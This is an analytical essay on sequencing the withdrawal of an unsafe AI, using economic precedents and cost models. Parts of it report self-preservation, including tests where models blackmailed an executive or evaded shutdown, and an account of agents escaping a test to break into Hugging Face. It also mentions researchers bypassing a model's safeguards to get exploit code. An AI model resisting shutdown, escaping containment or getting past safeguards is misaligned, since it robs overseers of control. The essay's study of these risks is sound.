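The main advantage of withdrawing a system in steps is the chance to turn back, which a date that nobody can change removes. The government could allow reversals during a trial under conditions set in advance, such as the new fraud screen missing twice as much fraud as the old one. After a successful trial, it would rule out going back to the model. If the replacement failed later, the banks would have to repair it or find another, which could be expensive. But an exception for emergencies would encourage the largest hauliers to claim an emergency whenever they had a bad week.

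The least harmful order may not be the most popular one. A clumsy new fraud screen would block honest customers' cards within days, whereas frightened patients might welcome the model's removal from hospitals. Roland would then advise starting with hospital notes, which in the example does 12 more units of harm than starting with fraud screening. If abandoning the withdrawal halfway would do 100 units of harm, the popular order is worth choosing only if it makes abandonment at least 12 percentage points less likely. Nobody could estimate that reduction precisely, but a government with a small majority might reasonably think it was large enough.

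Moving freight off the system one region at a time keeps each step small but temporarily favours the regions that go later. Hauliers in the first region would lose customers to firms across the boundary that still had the cheap scheduler, and those firms would then have a reason to oppose withdrawal in their own region. The government could charge the other regions to compensate the first, which would also make them less keen to wait.

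Parallel running conflicts with the aim of reducing danger, because the model keeps receiving confidential records throughout the test. The hospitals could do some of the testing with old or invented records that would do no harm if they leaked. Those tests would show whether the replacement produces usable notes, but doctors can find out whether they can manage a full ward with it only by treating real patients without the model.

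## How far do lessons from economic transitions apply to AI?

Most of the rules for sequencing a withdrawal come from economists thinking about steel quotas and state factories, so they apply to an AI system only where the two cases work alike.

Economic transitions most resemble an AI shutdown in that many parties rely on one coordinator and have no arrangement with each other to fall back on. A Soviet tractor factory got its engines because an official made the engine maker deliver them. In the country with the unsafe model, a depot has staff waiting when a lorry arrives because the scheduler gave the depot and the haulier the same time. Replacing either coordinator takes time even if everybody wants it gone. In both cases, some people also benefit from a half-finished change, such as managers trading oil at two prices or large hauliers that keep the scheduler after their competitors lose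 it.

### What is different about an AI system?

A government that closes a planning ministry can't reopen it a month later as it was, because its officials have found other jobs and factory managers have stopped obeying them. But an AI developer can store a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the same model again. Users got Fable 5 back in under three weeks. This is a reason to act quickly, since a government that only suspects a danger can switch the model off while it investigates and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. However, restoring the model doesn't bring back hauliers that went bankrupt without it, so the argument is strong for the first few days and gets weaker after that.

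Rival models, such as those that replaced Claude at the Pentagon, are another reason to move faster than the reformers of 1990, who had no second planner to switch to. If a rival already does the same work, much of the replacement exists before the withdrawal begins. But if every rival has the same fault, the country has to go back to people and ordinary software, and the post-communist transitions become a better guide than the Pentagon's change of models.

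The reformers also wanted an economy that few of their citizens had ever worked in, while a shutdown may aim only to restore the way hospitals and hauliers worked five years earlier, which people still know. Courts already enforce contracts and banks already lend, so a haulier that loses its AI scheduler doesn't have to wait for those institutions to develop, as a Russian factory did in 1992. These differences favour a fast shutdown while former dispatchers remember the job. Once they have retired, the old way of working is about as unfamiliar as the market was to a Soviet manager, and a staged shutdown becomes safer.

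Central planning was already failing when governments removed it, and some of the output that disappeared had been worthless. The freight scheduler may work very well apart from leaking records. If so, nearly every failed delivery would be a real loss to the country, which favours removing the scheduler in stages. A government that can still enforce its rules also has a better chance of managing a staged removal, something like China's dual track, than the Soviet government had.

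Officials and managers fought to keep central planning, but the plan itself could not resist abolition. A sufficiently capable AI system, however, might use a long withdrawal to prevent its own removal. Where that is a real possibility, it is a reason, perhaps a strong one, to withdraw the system quickly. This risk does not arise with a simple fraud screen that can only score payments.

On balance, these differences justify a faster shutdown than the post-communist record alone would, provided that a substitute exists or people can still do the work. The main exception is when a shutdown removes something that works, and the end of central planning is a poor guide to that case. Two governments have more recently removed a working input almost overnight.

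### India withdraws most of its cash

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced on television that the country's two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86 per cent of its currency by value. The government wanted to catch people hiding untaxed money, so it had kept the plan secret and printed few replacements. People could deposit their old notes but withdraw little new cash, because printing enough new notes took months. The amount of usable currency fell by about 75 per cent overnight.

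Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Cash and the Economy*, measured the effect by comparing districts, since new notes reached some places much faster than others. For each of 542 districts they divided the currency available after the announcement by the currency available before it. In December this ratio, *Z*, was 0.42 in the median district, 0.22 at the tenth percentile and 0.70 at the ninetieth. They then estimated

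change in ln *y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln *Z* + controls

where *y* is either the share of adults in work or the brightness of the district at night, as seen by satellite. The term *β*₀ absorbs whatever affected the whole country at the time, such as a change in the oil price. Night lights were useful because India's quarterly output figures do not directly measure informal businesses, which employ about 81 per cent of workers and deal mostly in cash. The official figures showed no clear dip.

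The comparison would be misleading if the central bank had sent new notes first to districts that were about to do well anyway. That seems unlikely, because very few officials knew of the plan beforehand, the bank could not have known exactly where the old notes were, and well-supplied and poorly supplied districts had followed similar trends until November.

The estimate of *β*₁ was 0.034 for employment and 0.12 for night lights. ln *Z* differs by about 1.16 between districts at the tenth and ninetieth percentiles, so the worse-supplied district lost about 4 per cent more of its employment and 14 per cent more of its light. Earlier research on many countries suggests that output changes by about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent change in light, which implies that the worse-supplied district also lost roughly 4 per cent more of its output. The employment result is less robust than the night-lights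 result. If districts where the survey reached few people count as much as the rest, it shrinks to 2.6 per cent and could be due to chance.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues add up the district effects and conclude that the shortage lowered national economic activity by roughly 3 per cent or more in November and December. The true figure may be higher because people without cash also bought less from other districts, which a comparison between districts misses. The median district had 83 per cent of its former currency by March 2017 and all of it by June, and the effects on jobs and lights faded over the same months.

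A loss of 3 per cent is small compared with a 75 per cent cut in cash, which most Indians used every day. People found other ways to pay. Between October and December, card payments in shops rose about sixfold and payments from e-wallets, which work like prepaid cards, doubled. Both grew fastest where cash was scarcest. People's money was also safe in the bank, and they knew that new notes were coming. Some of the switch to electronic payments lasted. In June 2017, after cash had returned, e-wallet payments in the typical district were still more than three times their October level.

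Even so, the replacement notes caused problems that longer preparation might have avoided. Many cash machines were out of service until technicians recalibrated them for the new notes. In November alone, the central bank issued 21 press releases changing the rules, and people were confused about how much they could deposit or withdraw. The secrecy that kept tax evaders from preparing also kept the banks from preparing. If a government feared an AI system and hid a planned shutdown from it, its hospitals would be unable to prepare either.

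The Indian estimate can't be used to predict the effects of a permanent shutdown, which would remove an input completely, because every district in the data had kept some of its cash or received some new notes. The formula makes employment proportional to *Z* raised to the power 0.034. Employment therefore falls by about 3 per cent when *Z* is 0.42, but when *Z* is zero the formula gives the absurd result of total unemployment.

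### Sri Lanka bans chemical fertiliser

Sri Lanka came much closer to losing an input completely. In September 2020 its agriculture minister was still planning to increase the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30 per cent over three years. The following April, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on agrochemical imports, which took effect on 6 May 2021. The stated reasons were health and the environment, but the country was also running out of foreign currency and spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser.

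Sri Lankan farming had adapted to chemical fertilizer much as the hospitals in the example have adapted to their model. According to IWMI, an international water research institute, scientists had bred the country's high-yield rice expecting farmers to use plenty of chemical fertilizer, and decades of subsidies had encouraged farmers to grow the rice.

Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, used customs records, official harvest figures and satellite images to trace the effects of the ban. Fertiliser imports fell by 99 per cent within four months. In the main growing season after the ban, farmers planted as much land as before, but rice yields dropped by 32 per cent, and the weather does not explain the drop. A year after the ban began, foreign sales by exporters of the crops that need most fertiliser had fallen by 33 per cent relative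 to those of other agricultural exporters. Tea output also fell, from 299 million kilograms in 2021 to 252 million in 2022, a drop of 16 per cent, according to Daily FT's *Tea industry in 2025*.

Farmers and firms tried to replace the fertiliser. The number of organic fertiliser producers rose from about 27 to more than 200 by the end of 2021, but they competed for the same manure and plant waste, and some of the fertiliser sold was mud from reservoirs. A farmer also needs about 2.4 tonnes of good compost to supply the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea, the main chemical fertiliser for rice.

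Even a slower change would probably have left the country without enough organic nitrogen for its rice. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025), in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, calculated how much nitrogen the country could get from organic sources under two scenarios. In the first, farmers used all the compost, straw and manure they could readily obtain in 2021. In the second, the government spent four years building up supply, until the country composted 80 to 90 per cent of its biodegradable waste and collected nearly all the sludge from its septic tanks. Their cost figures imply that rice alone would have lacked about 83 per cent of its nitrogen in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second. Covering the remaining gap with imported seaweed fertiliser would have cost $159 million a year, more than the $114 million that urea for the entire rice crop used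 to cost.

Withdrawing in stages would therefore have reduced the damage, but the withdrawal could not have been completed because no adequate replacement existed. Stages would have worked better for coconuts, because Drechsel and colleagues found that coconut plantations, which are close to the towns that produce most of the waste, had the best chance of changing over entirely. Starting with coconuts would have taught the government something about compost before it risked its main food crop.

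### The ban ends but the shortage doesn't

After protests and reports of poor harvests, the government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021. Farmers still couldn't get enough fertiliser. World prices reached record levels, the rupee lost nearly half its value in 2022, and neither the government nor private importers could provide the bank guarantees that foreign sellers wanted. An AI developer trying to restart a stored model could face a similar obstacle if, for example, it had given up its computing capacity to another customer.

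Recovery has been slow. Donors paid for fertiliser, and WFP, the United Nations' food aid agency, reported that yields in the 2022/23 main season were 12 per cent higher than in the season before. That may overstate the recovery, because the earlier season was a secondary one. According to UC Davis, rice yields in the 2023/24 main season were still about 14 per cent below their level before the ban. The Morning's *Tea production* (2026) reports that tea output reached only 264 million kilograms in 2025. That is 12 per cent below 2021, though only 5 per cent below 2020. Tea Exporters Association Sri Lanka's *Sri Lanka Tea Production* (2026) shows a further fall of about 3 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

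The ban coincided with Sri Lanka's worst economic crisis since independence, so this may not be hysteresis. When United Nations agencies assessed the 2022 harvest, the Food and Agriculture Organization attributed the poor rice crop mostly to reduced fertiliser use, while the World Food Programme emphasised the economic crisis. Both can be right, because the crisis was one reason farmers had no fertiliser. It may even have been the reason for the ban. Even without the ban, Sri Lanka might have been unable to pay for enough fertiliser by 2022.

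The first harvest is therefore good evidence of what happens to rice without fertiliser, but weaker evidence of how much harm the decision to ban it did. The later figures are even weaker evidence of that harm. The Morning attributes the disappointing tea crop of 2025 partly to extreme weather and partly to smallholders using less fertiliser, which is a continuing shortage rather than a lasting effect of the temporary one.

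The total harm is even harder to estimate. In 2023 Ghose and colleagues estimated that the ban did as much harm as a 1.5 per cent cut in the average person's income. *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) puts the figure at 7.3 per cent. The earlier model treated the ban as a rise in the cost of importing fertiliser, set to match the observed price increase. In that model, fertiliser use halved and yields fell by no more than 14 per cent for any crop, far less than the actual fall for rice. The later model treats the ban as a limit on quantity, which is closer to what the government did. With that change, lost exports cancel only 48 per cent of the savings on imports, whereas in the earlier model the country lost more in exports than it saved on fertiliser.

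### Which lessons carry over?

The lesson that replacements matter does carry over to AI. India lost most of its cash and Sri Lanka nearly all its imported fertiliser, both with almost no warning. Indians could pay by card within days, and economic activity fell by about 3 per cent. Sri Lankan farmers had no comparable substitute and lost about a third of their rice yield. The first figure covers a whole economy and the second a single crop, but the contrast is consistent with the post-communist evidence.

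The harm from breaking links also depends on how quickly people can replace them. In India, cash connected far more buyers and sellers than any Soviet ministry did, but the harm was modest because people could quickly remake most of those links by other means. Someone who only counted the links at risk would have predicted a catastrophe. For the freight scheduler, the number of hauliers that use it therefore matters less than whether a haulier and a depot can agree on a delivery time by telephone, and how many deliveries a day they could arrange that way.

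Estimates of the size and duration of economic losses do not apply to AI. Output fell by about 35 per cent in the former Soviet Union and took a decade or more to recover, while India was back to normal within months. Even for a single event, the same three researchers produced estimates of the loss that differ nearly fivefold. A health minister could not use an average of such figures to estimate the harm from removing the note-drafting model.

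The minister could get a better figure by turning the AI off in a few hospitals, but would have to be careful in scaling that figure up to all hospitals. In the 2026 economic model of Sri Lanka, crop prices rose and wages fell when every farm lost its fertiliser at once, and farmers' responses offset 39 per cent of the loss in rice yields. An estimate that ignored those responses would have overstated the loss. A small hospital trial would probably lead to an estimate that is too low, because the hospitals in it can borrow staff from others, which would be harder if every hospital lost the AI at once.

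## When is immediate shutdown better than a staged one?

A simple calculation roughly illustrates how dangerous an AI must be before shutting it down immediately is better than building replacements first. It uses invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm, and is not a published model.

Suppose the country can withdraw its unsafe AI over any number of months, *T*. A longer withdrawal gives people more time to prepare, but each extra month helps less than the one before:

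*C*(*T*) = *C*₁ + (*C*₀ − *C*₁)*e*⁻ᵏᵀ

Here *C*₀ is the harm of removal if the AI stops today, *C*₁ is the harm that no amount of preparation can prevent, and *k* measures how quickly preparation helps. In each month that the AI runs, it has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. If *p* is small, the expected loss over the whole withdrawal is about *pLT*. A staged withdrawal then does less harm than an immediate shutdown when

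*pLT* < (*C*₀ − *C*₁)(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵀ)

This is the earlier inequality, *K* < *R*₀ − *R*₁, with each term spelled out. For any *T* above zero, 1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵀ is smaller than *kT*, so the right-hand side is always smaller than *k*(*C*₀ − *C*₁)*T*. No staged withdrawal, however long or short, can therefore do less harm than immediate shutdown if

*pL* ≥ *k*(*C*₀ − *C*₁)

The country should shut the AI down immediately if leaving it on is expected to cause at least as much loss per month as preparation would prevent per month at the start, when preparation helps most.

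If *C*₀ is 100, *C*₁ is 20 and *k* is 0.25, that threshold is 20 a month. At an expected loss of 5 a month, the best withdrawal takes about five and a half months and does 68 units of harm, 40 from removal and 28 from the AI while it runs. Immediate shutdown would do 100. At an expected loss of 25 a month, even a one-month withdrawal would do 107 units of harm, so the country should switch the AI off immediately.

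The country could also keep the AI and wait for the developer to repair it, accepting a loss of *pL* every month until then.

| Expected loss per month | Best withdrawal period | Total harm | Keeping the AI does less harm if a repair arrives within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 36 | 36 months |
| 5 | 5.5 months | 68 | 13.5 months |
| 10 | 2.8 months | 88 | 8.8 months |
| 25 | none (stop at once) | 100 | 4 months |

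Keeping the AI running is best if the danger is slight or a repair is close. Even at 25 units of harm a month, running it for three more months would do 75 units of harm, less than an immediate shutdown would. But if the repair took a year, the harm would be 300 units. A developer that wants to keep its customers also has a reason to promise an early date.

Whether to shut down slowly depends on how much of the harm preparation can prevent, and how soon, rather than on the size of the harm alone. If preparation could only reduce the harm from 100 to 90, the threshold would drop from 20 a month to 2.5, and above that the only choice would be between stopping now and keeping the AI.

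### Danger and dependence that change over time

The calculation assumes that the AI stays equally dangerous until its last day. Suppose instead that the expected loss is 25 units of harm a month, but that barring the AI from confidential records would cut it to 5 on the first day and cause 10 units of harm itself. The country could then withdraw the rest over five and a half months and suffer about 78 units in total instead of 100. So a staged withdrawal can be right even for a very dangerous AI, provided the first stage removes most of the danger.

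Fable 5 came back on similar terms, without the function that had caused the alarm. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

The calculation also treats *C*₀ as fixed, although dependence tends to grow. If *C*₀ rises by 2 for every month that the government does nothing, an immediate shutdown will do 124 units of harm after a year, and the threshold will have risen from 20 to 26. The government should have immediately shut down an AI with an expected loss of 25 a month, but after a year's delay a brief staged withdrawal is slightly better. The expected loss over that year is 300 units. The delay may therefore have been a mistake even if the government is right that an abrupt shutdown has become too harmful.

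### What if the alarm is false?

Suppose running the AI causes an expected loss of 25 a month if the alarm is right and zero if it is wrong. If the country had to commit to one course now, immediate shutdown would be best only if the alarm were at least 80 per cent likely to be right. At even odds, the expected loss averages 12.5 a month, and withdrawing the AI over about two months does slightly less harm than shutting it down immediately.

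The government may have suspended Fable 5 over a false alarm. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce exploit code. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the suspension prevented very little. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding that outsiders could check.

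A more accurate alarm does not always help, because its value also depends on what people do when it sounds. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) examines alarms that make an AI agent abandon a task and start again. In one example, the same alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts always fail, makes no difference if 10 per cent of them succeed, and raises it by 35 points if 80 per cent succeed. In a hospital, the fallback takes the place of the fresh attempt. If nobody can write notes without the AI, a better alarm does not make switching it off less harmful.

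*RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, calculates the acceptable number of false alarms as the loss avoided by stopping real failures early, divided by the extra loss from a needless stop. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown. If a justified shutdown prevents 90 units of harm and a needless one causes 15, one justified shutdown makes up for six needless ones.

People also fail to stop things they should. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. A lack of incidents is also not good evidence that an alarm is false, because a more capable AI may be better at avoiding misbehaviour that people would notice.

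Sometimes the danger is real but nobody knows which AI is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was behind it emerged as a key need. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face only had to block an intruder, but a government could hardly switch off a national freight scheduler on so little evidence, especially if a different AI might be responsible.

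### Pausing before deciding

A government that doubts an alarm can pause the AI while investigators check whether the danger is real, rather than shutting it down permanently or leaving it running. Suppose the investigation takes at most a month, and a month's pause does 15 units of harm, including the damage to firms that do not survive it. If the AI instead keeps running during that month, people can prepare, which lowers the harm of a later shutdown from 100 units to 82.

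| Course | Harm if the danger is real | Harm if the alarm is false | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down permanently now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause for a month, then decide | 100 | 15 | 58 |
| Run for a month while preparing, then decide | 107 | 0 | 54 |

Waiting for the evidence nearly halves the expected harm, whether the AI is on or off in the meantime. Pausing the AI during the wait is better than leaving it running if the alarm is more than about 67 per cent likely to be right. If the pause did only 5 units of harm, that threshold would fall to 41 per cent, so a country that can pause its AI with little harm can act on weaker evidence.

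Part of this gain comes from keeping options open. According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to choose differently later has its own value, which they called "quasi-option value". A catastrophe caused by the AI would be irreversible, and a short pause usually destroys fewer options than either that or a permanent shutdown. People could still use the argument against shutting down, because bankrupt hauliers do not come back.

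A pause is reversible only if somebody keeps the AI's weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* objects that this could be reckless if an AI was shut down because it was dangerous, since outsiders might steal the weights, or the AI or a related system might copy them elsewhere. Storing the weights offline would reduce that risk. Deleting them makes sense only if the government is nearly certain that nobody should ever run the AI again, and it will rarely be that certain in the first weeks after an alarm.

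Restarting can also go wrong. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the threat brings back the original danger. In the Fable episode, Anthropic first restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5, and released Fable 5 to everyone only after it had a new classifier. Perez points out that most laws on stopping AI include almost no rules on when it may run again. Without those rules, a restart may depend on politics as much as evidence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement between the company and the government as a "fragile truce".

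### What if announcing the withdrawal makes the AI more dangerous?

With an expected loss of 5 a month, the danger would have to quadruple on the day of the announcement for immediate shutdown to be the best option. If the danger only doubled, the best withdrawal period would shrink from five and a half months to under three.

Laboratory tests give some reason to expect more misbehaviour from a system that faces shutdown. Anthropic reports that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. In other tests that Perez describes, leading models in a simulated company threatened to blackmail an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs after learning that the company planned to decommission them. These situations were contrived, however, and in a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was one of the rarer kinds of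 misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the most thorough of these experiments. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

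Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that an AI would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. That reading is fair, but the result is not very reassuring either. An explanation that works on a model that misunderstood its instructions may not work on one pursuing some other goal, and all three models date from 2025.

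The operator can limit the danger before announcing a shutdown. As Perez points out, a language model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions. The government could first revoke the freight scheduler's passwords and let it only suggest routes for people to approve, then withdraw it over several months with less risk from resistance. This would not work for an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere or could manipulate the people approving its suggestions. If the government had good evidence of either, it should probably stop the AI without notice and accept the greater harm of sudden removal.

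### When shutdown itself costs lives

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan stopped using nuclear power within 14 months and burned more imported fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. Prices rose by up to 38 per cent in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and much less in regions that had used little of it. The paper compares monthly prices, temperatures and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

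Neidell and colleagues compare this with the deaths from the accident, which they put at 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Since the 21 cities contain only 28 per cent of Japan's population, the researchers conclude that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident did. If the death rate were the same in the rest of the country, the shutdown would have killed about 4,600 people.

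However, the comparison does not show that shutting down was a mistake, because stopping the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The right comparison is with the future accidents that the shutdown may have prevented, which nobody can observe. Neidell and colleagues left the comparison with the past accident out of the abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*.

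The estimate of the deaths still matters because nobody could have identified the victims. A doctor treating an old man for a heart attack in January does not record the price of electricity. If removing the freight scheduler made food and medicine more expensive, any resulting deaths would be just as hard to identify, and a government that counted only cancelled deliveries would underestimate *C*₀.

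Cyberattacks that disable hospital computers show the danger to patients more directly. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 316 harms from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit. Those at risk included patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom minutes matter, and patients with cancer or diabetes, whose treatment relies on digital systems and who can get worse quickly. Some unborn babies died after monitoring systems failed. The review cannot be used to estimate how often such harms occur.

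The total effect of suddenly losing a system can be modest. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found no significant change in overall hospital activity in England during the week of the 2017 attack, although infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. A nationwide shutdown of a note-drafting model would leave no unaffected hospitals to take in patients, as there were during the attack, but losing the model is much less serious than losing patient records and scanners.

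A shutdown may also come when a country is least able to cope with it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which AI systems cause worsening blackouts, governments pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and public services deteriorate. The estimate of $2.26 trillion assumes that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. It covers only the missing electricity, not the additional harm of removing the AI during those blackouts.

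### When the possible loss is human extinction

Suppose an immediate shutdown would kill a million people and a staged withdrawal over a year would kill 200,000. The staged withdrawal would save 800,000 lives, or one in 10,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. If only the lives of people now alive count, the staged withdrawal is better as long as the AI has less than a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody during that year. If extinction would also prevent the lives of a thousand future people for every person now alive, and those lives count equally, the limit is one in ten million.

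If an AI is deliberately undermining human control and threatens humanity's existence, Gruetzemacher's proposed response includes shutting down power and production, with "catastrophic collateral damage accepted to prevent existential outcome". He recognises that losing power could threaten the life support of billions of people. For accidental failures, he instead recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset.

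Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure for it. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the harm avoided by a slower withdrawal could not plausibly justify leaving such a system on for a year.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that doing without superintelligence also costs lives, since about 170,000 people die every day and it might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If *x* is the risk that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

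(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended remaining life only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. He also deliberately leaves out future generations. His argument therefore does not support keeping a dangerous freight scheduler, which would not extend anyone's life by centuries, but it does show that a shutdown can cause deaths by giving up future benefits as well as by disrupting services.

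Others doubt that the danger is large enough to justify such drastic measures. Thorstad argues that an AI's general tendency to preserve itself does not show that it would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, because it may also have goals that a catastrophe would ruin. He adds that some proposed ways of making AI easier to shut down would seriously reduce its performance. Sienicki and Sienicki take the danger more seriously but insist that showing AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to establish that it would cause extinction, because people live in many different places and can adapt.

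Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses 75 per cent for AI development at full speed with little safety work, treats that as the top of the range, and also tries 25, 10 and 5 per cent. It cites surveys with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. All these figures are far above one in 10,000, but they concern AI development in general. A simple fraud screen may account for none of that risk, in which case switching it off would do harm without reducing the risk of extinction.

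The owner may not be able to choose how quickly the system is shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects if they fear losing control or being dominated, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If a country's freight and hospitals relied on the same data centres, such an attack could cause an immediate shutdown that the country had not prepared for.

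### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts. Thorstad and the people he criticises disagree about how AI systems would behave, and better experiments could narrow that disagreement. How fast hospitals can build replacements is also a factual question, and it is much easier to answer. For an AI that leaks records, nearly all the disagreement is likely to be about facts.

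When extinction is possible, people can agree on every estimate and still choose differently, depending on whether they count future people. Suppose two officials accept that an immediate shutdown would kill 800,000 more people than a staged one, and that the AI has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone during a staged shutdown. The first official counts only people now alive, so the risk amounts to 80,000 expected lives lost, and she prefers the staged shutdown. The second also counts a thousand future people for each person now alive, which raises the expected loss to about 80 million lives, so he prefers to shut the system down immediately.

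A third official might reject both calculations. She may think it wrong to kill 800,000 people for certain to avoid a disaster that will almost surely never happen, or she may think no government should gamble with everyone's life at any odds. More evidence about the AI could change the one-in-100,000 estimate, but it cannot settle which principle she should hold.

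## What can be done in advance to keep shutdown affordable?

Officials who would make opposite choices in an emergency can still agree, years beforehand, to reduce the harm a sudden shutdown would do. In the earlier calculation, stopping the AI at once did 100 units of harm, 20 of which no preparation could prevent. If the country had already prepared enough to cut the total to 40, the threshold for immediate shutdown would fall from an expected loss of 20 units a month to 5, so the government could justify stopping a much less dangerous AI overnight.

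Preparation costs money every year, and the shutdown may never come. If *q* is the yearly chance of having to stop the AI suddenly, this preparation is worth up to 60*q* units a year, or 1.2 units if the chance is 2 per cent. The main argument for making preparation compulsory is that a bank deciding for itself will spend less than this, because much of the harm would fall on its customers and on other firms.

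### Fallbacks and second suppliers

Under a proposal called "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to have a tested way of moving important work from a dangerous model to a safer, usually weaker one. In the proposal's example, a customer of OpenAI uses GPT-5, then still a future model, to watch for cyberattacks. When OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are planning an attack together, it warns customers who use the model for cyber-defence and immediately reroutes their requests to GPT-4, adjusting the prompts to suit the older model. The customer also puts human security experts on call, because GPT-4 will miss more attacks. GPT-5 returns after OpenAI has found and fixed the cause.

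Rerouting requests to an older, weaker model is technically feasible, since Anthropic already does this when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request. But blocked requests are a small share of Fable 5's work, so this is little evidence of how a hospital would manage if every request went to the weaker model.

An older model from the same developer is probably the easiest AI fallback to set up. The customer's software already connects to it, and shutting down the dangerous model frees computing capacity to run it. However, the two models may share a fault in their training, and an outage at the developer or its cloud provider could stop both.

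A bank could guard against this by keeping a second supplier or a simple rule-based fraud screen. It would have to pay for the extra system and keep testing it, preferably on real payments. Suppose the main model misses 10 per cent of fraud and the fallback misses 20 per cent. If the bank sends 5 per cent of its payments through the fallback all year, it will miss 10.5 per cent of fraud overall. In return, its staff will know how to run the fallback and how much fraud it misses.

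A second supplier helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Reliability engineers call the share of failures with a common cause *β*. If each supplier is down for a fraction *p* of the time, both are down together for about

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If a bank has two AI suppliers, each down 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, it would lose both for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's failures also take down the other, it would lose both for about nine and a half hours. Halving the second supplier's separate failures would cut that by only about 20 minutes, while halving the shared failures would cut it by more than four hours. A bank should therefore check which cloud a second supplier runs on before checking how reliable the supplier is.

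Customers can also ask for exit rights in their contracts. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the US government needs both the contractual right and the technical ability to freeze an approved version of a mission-critical AI, return to an earlier one, and keep operating if its relationship with the supplier fails. The Pentagon, which now has agreements with several AI companies, can probably insist on such terms, but a small haulier probably cannot.

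### Practice and drills

For some work, people are the only independent fallback, and they need practice. The direct loss of time is easy to estimate. If the note-drafting model saves a doctor an hour a day, and she works without it one day in ten, the hospital loses an average of six minutes of her time a day. The hospital also has to keep its old templates and software usable, which would help in a real shutdown.

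It is much harder to say how much practice is enough. In the model by Park and colleagues, people who delegate a fixed share *D* of their work eventually settle at a capability of roughly

*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

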